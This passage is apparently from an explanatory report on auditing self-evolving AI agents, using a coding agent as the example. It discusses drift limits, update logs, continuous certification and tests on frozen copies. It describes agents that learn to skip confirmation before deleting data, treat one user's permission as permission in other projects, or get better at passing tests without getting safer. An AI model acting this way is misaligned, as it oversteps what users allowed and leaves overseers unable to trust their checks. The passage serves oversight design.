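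Ordinary users could unintentionally cause similar problems in the coding agent. Many would find its confirmation requests annoying, and if it learned from their reactions, it might gradually stop asking. An agent that learns only through memory could save a note that one user allowed it to delete old logs. The note is harmless as a record of that decision, but becomes dangerous if the agent later treats it as permission to delete logs in another project. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that auditors should examine how such a change alters what the agent may use the stored information for, as well as the information itself and the final behaviour.

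The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists four possible responses, none of them fully developed. The first is a drift limit, which triggers a new evaluation when the model has moved too far from its audited state. *RADE* (2026) provides a simple measure, the share of requests whose outcome changes between consecutive versions, for example from asking permission to acting. The coding company should also compare each day's agent with the audited version, as it does for ordinary updates. A change in outcome may be an improvement, so someone has to read the affected cases.

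Update logs would record what the model learned from, when, and how its weights changed. They would help investigators find the cause of a bad update and restore the model to an earlier state, but they would not prevent the update. If the agent began skipping confirmations in March, the company could check which feedback it had learned from just before then.

Developers could also separate the stable parts of the system from the parts that learn. This is easiest outside the network, where the program that enforces confirmations can stay fixed while the agent learns a customer's coding style. Separating them inside the network is much harder, because nobody knows how to keep safe behaviour in one set of weights and new skills in another. Even if the weights that detect destructive commands never changed, the learning parts might start sending them different signals.

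Continuous certification would replace a single approval with permanent monitoring, possibly with live access for regulators. The auditor would still have to decide how often to run full tests. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) estimates how long a firm that had evaluated its agent in 14 batches could go without testing. After about five weeks, unexplained drift would leave the firm unable to detect a change as large as the biggest effect of any of its updates. The uncertainty range is 1 to 21 weeks, so the firm could not safely base a schedule on the five-week figure alone.

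If a model learns from everything it does, frequent testing may make it better at passing the tests without making it safer. The auditor can reduce this risk by copying the model's current weights and memory, switching off learning in the copy, running fresh tasks on it and then deleting it. The results should also stay out of the training data. An outside auditor who can only use the public product can't make such a copy, so the model may learn from every test task.

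Tests on a frozen copy show only how the agent behaves now. To examine how learning might change it, the auditor could leave learning on in several other copies, give each a different simulated month of customer feedback, including complaints about confirmation requests, and then test them all. If most of the copies stopped asking for confirmation before deleting data, the company would know that its learning process was unsafe, even if the agent in service still passed every test.
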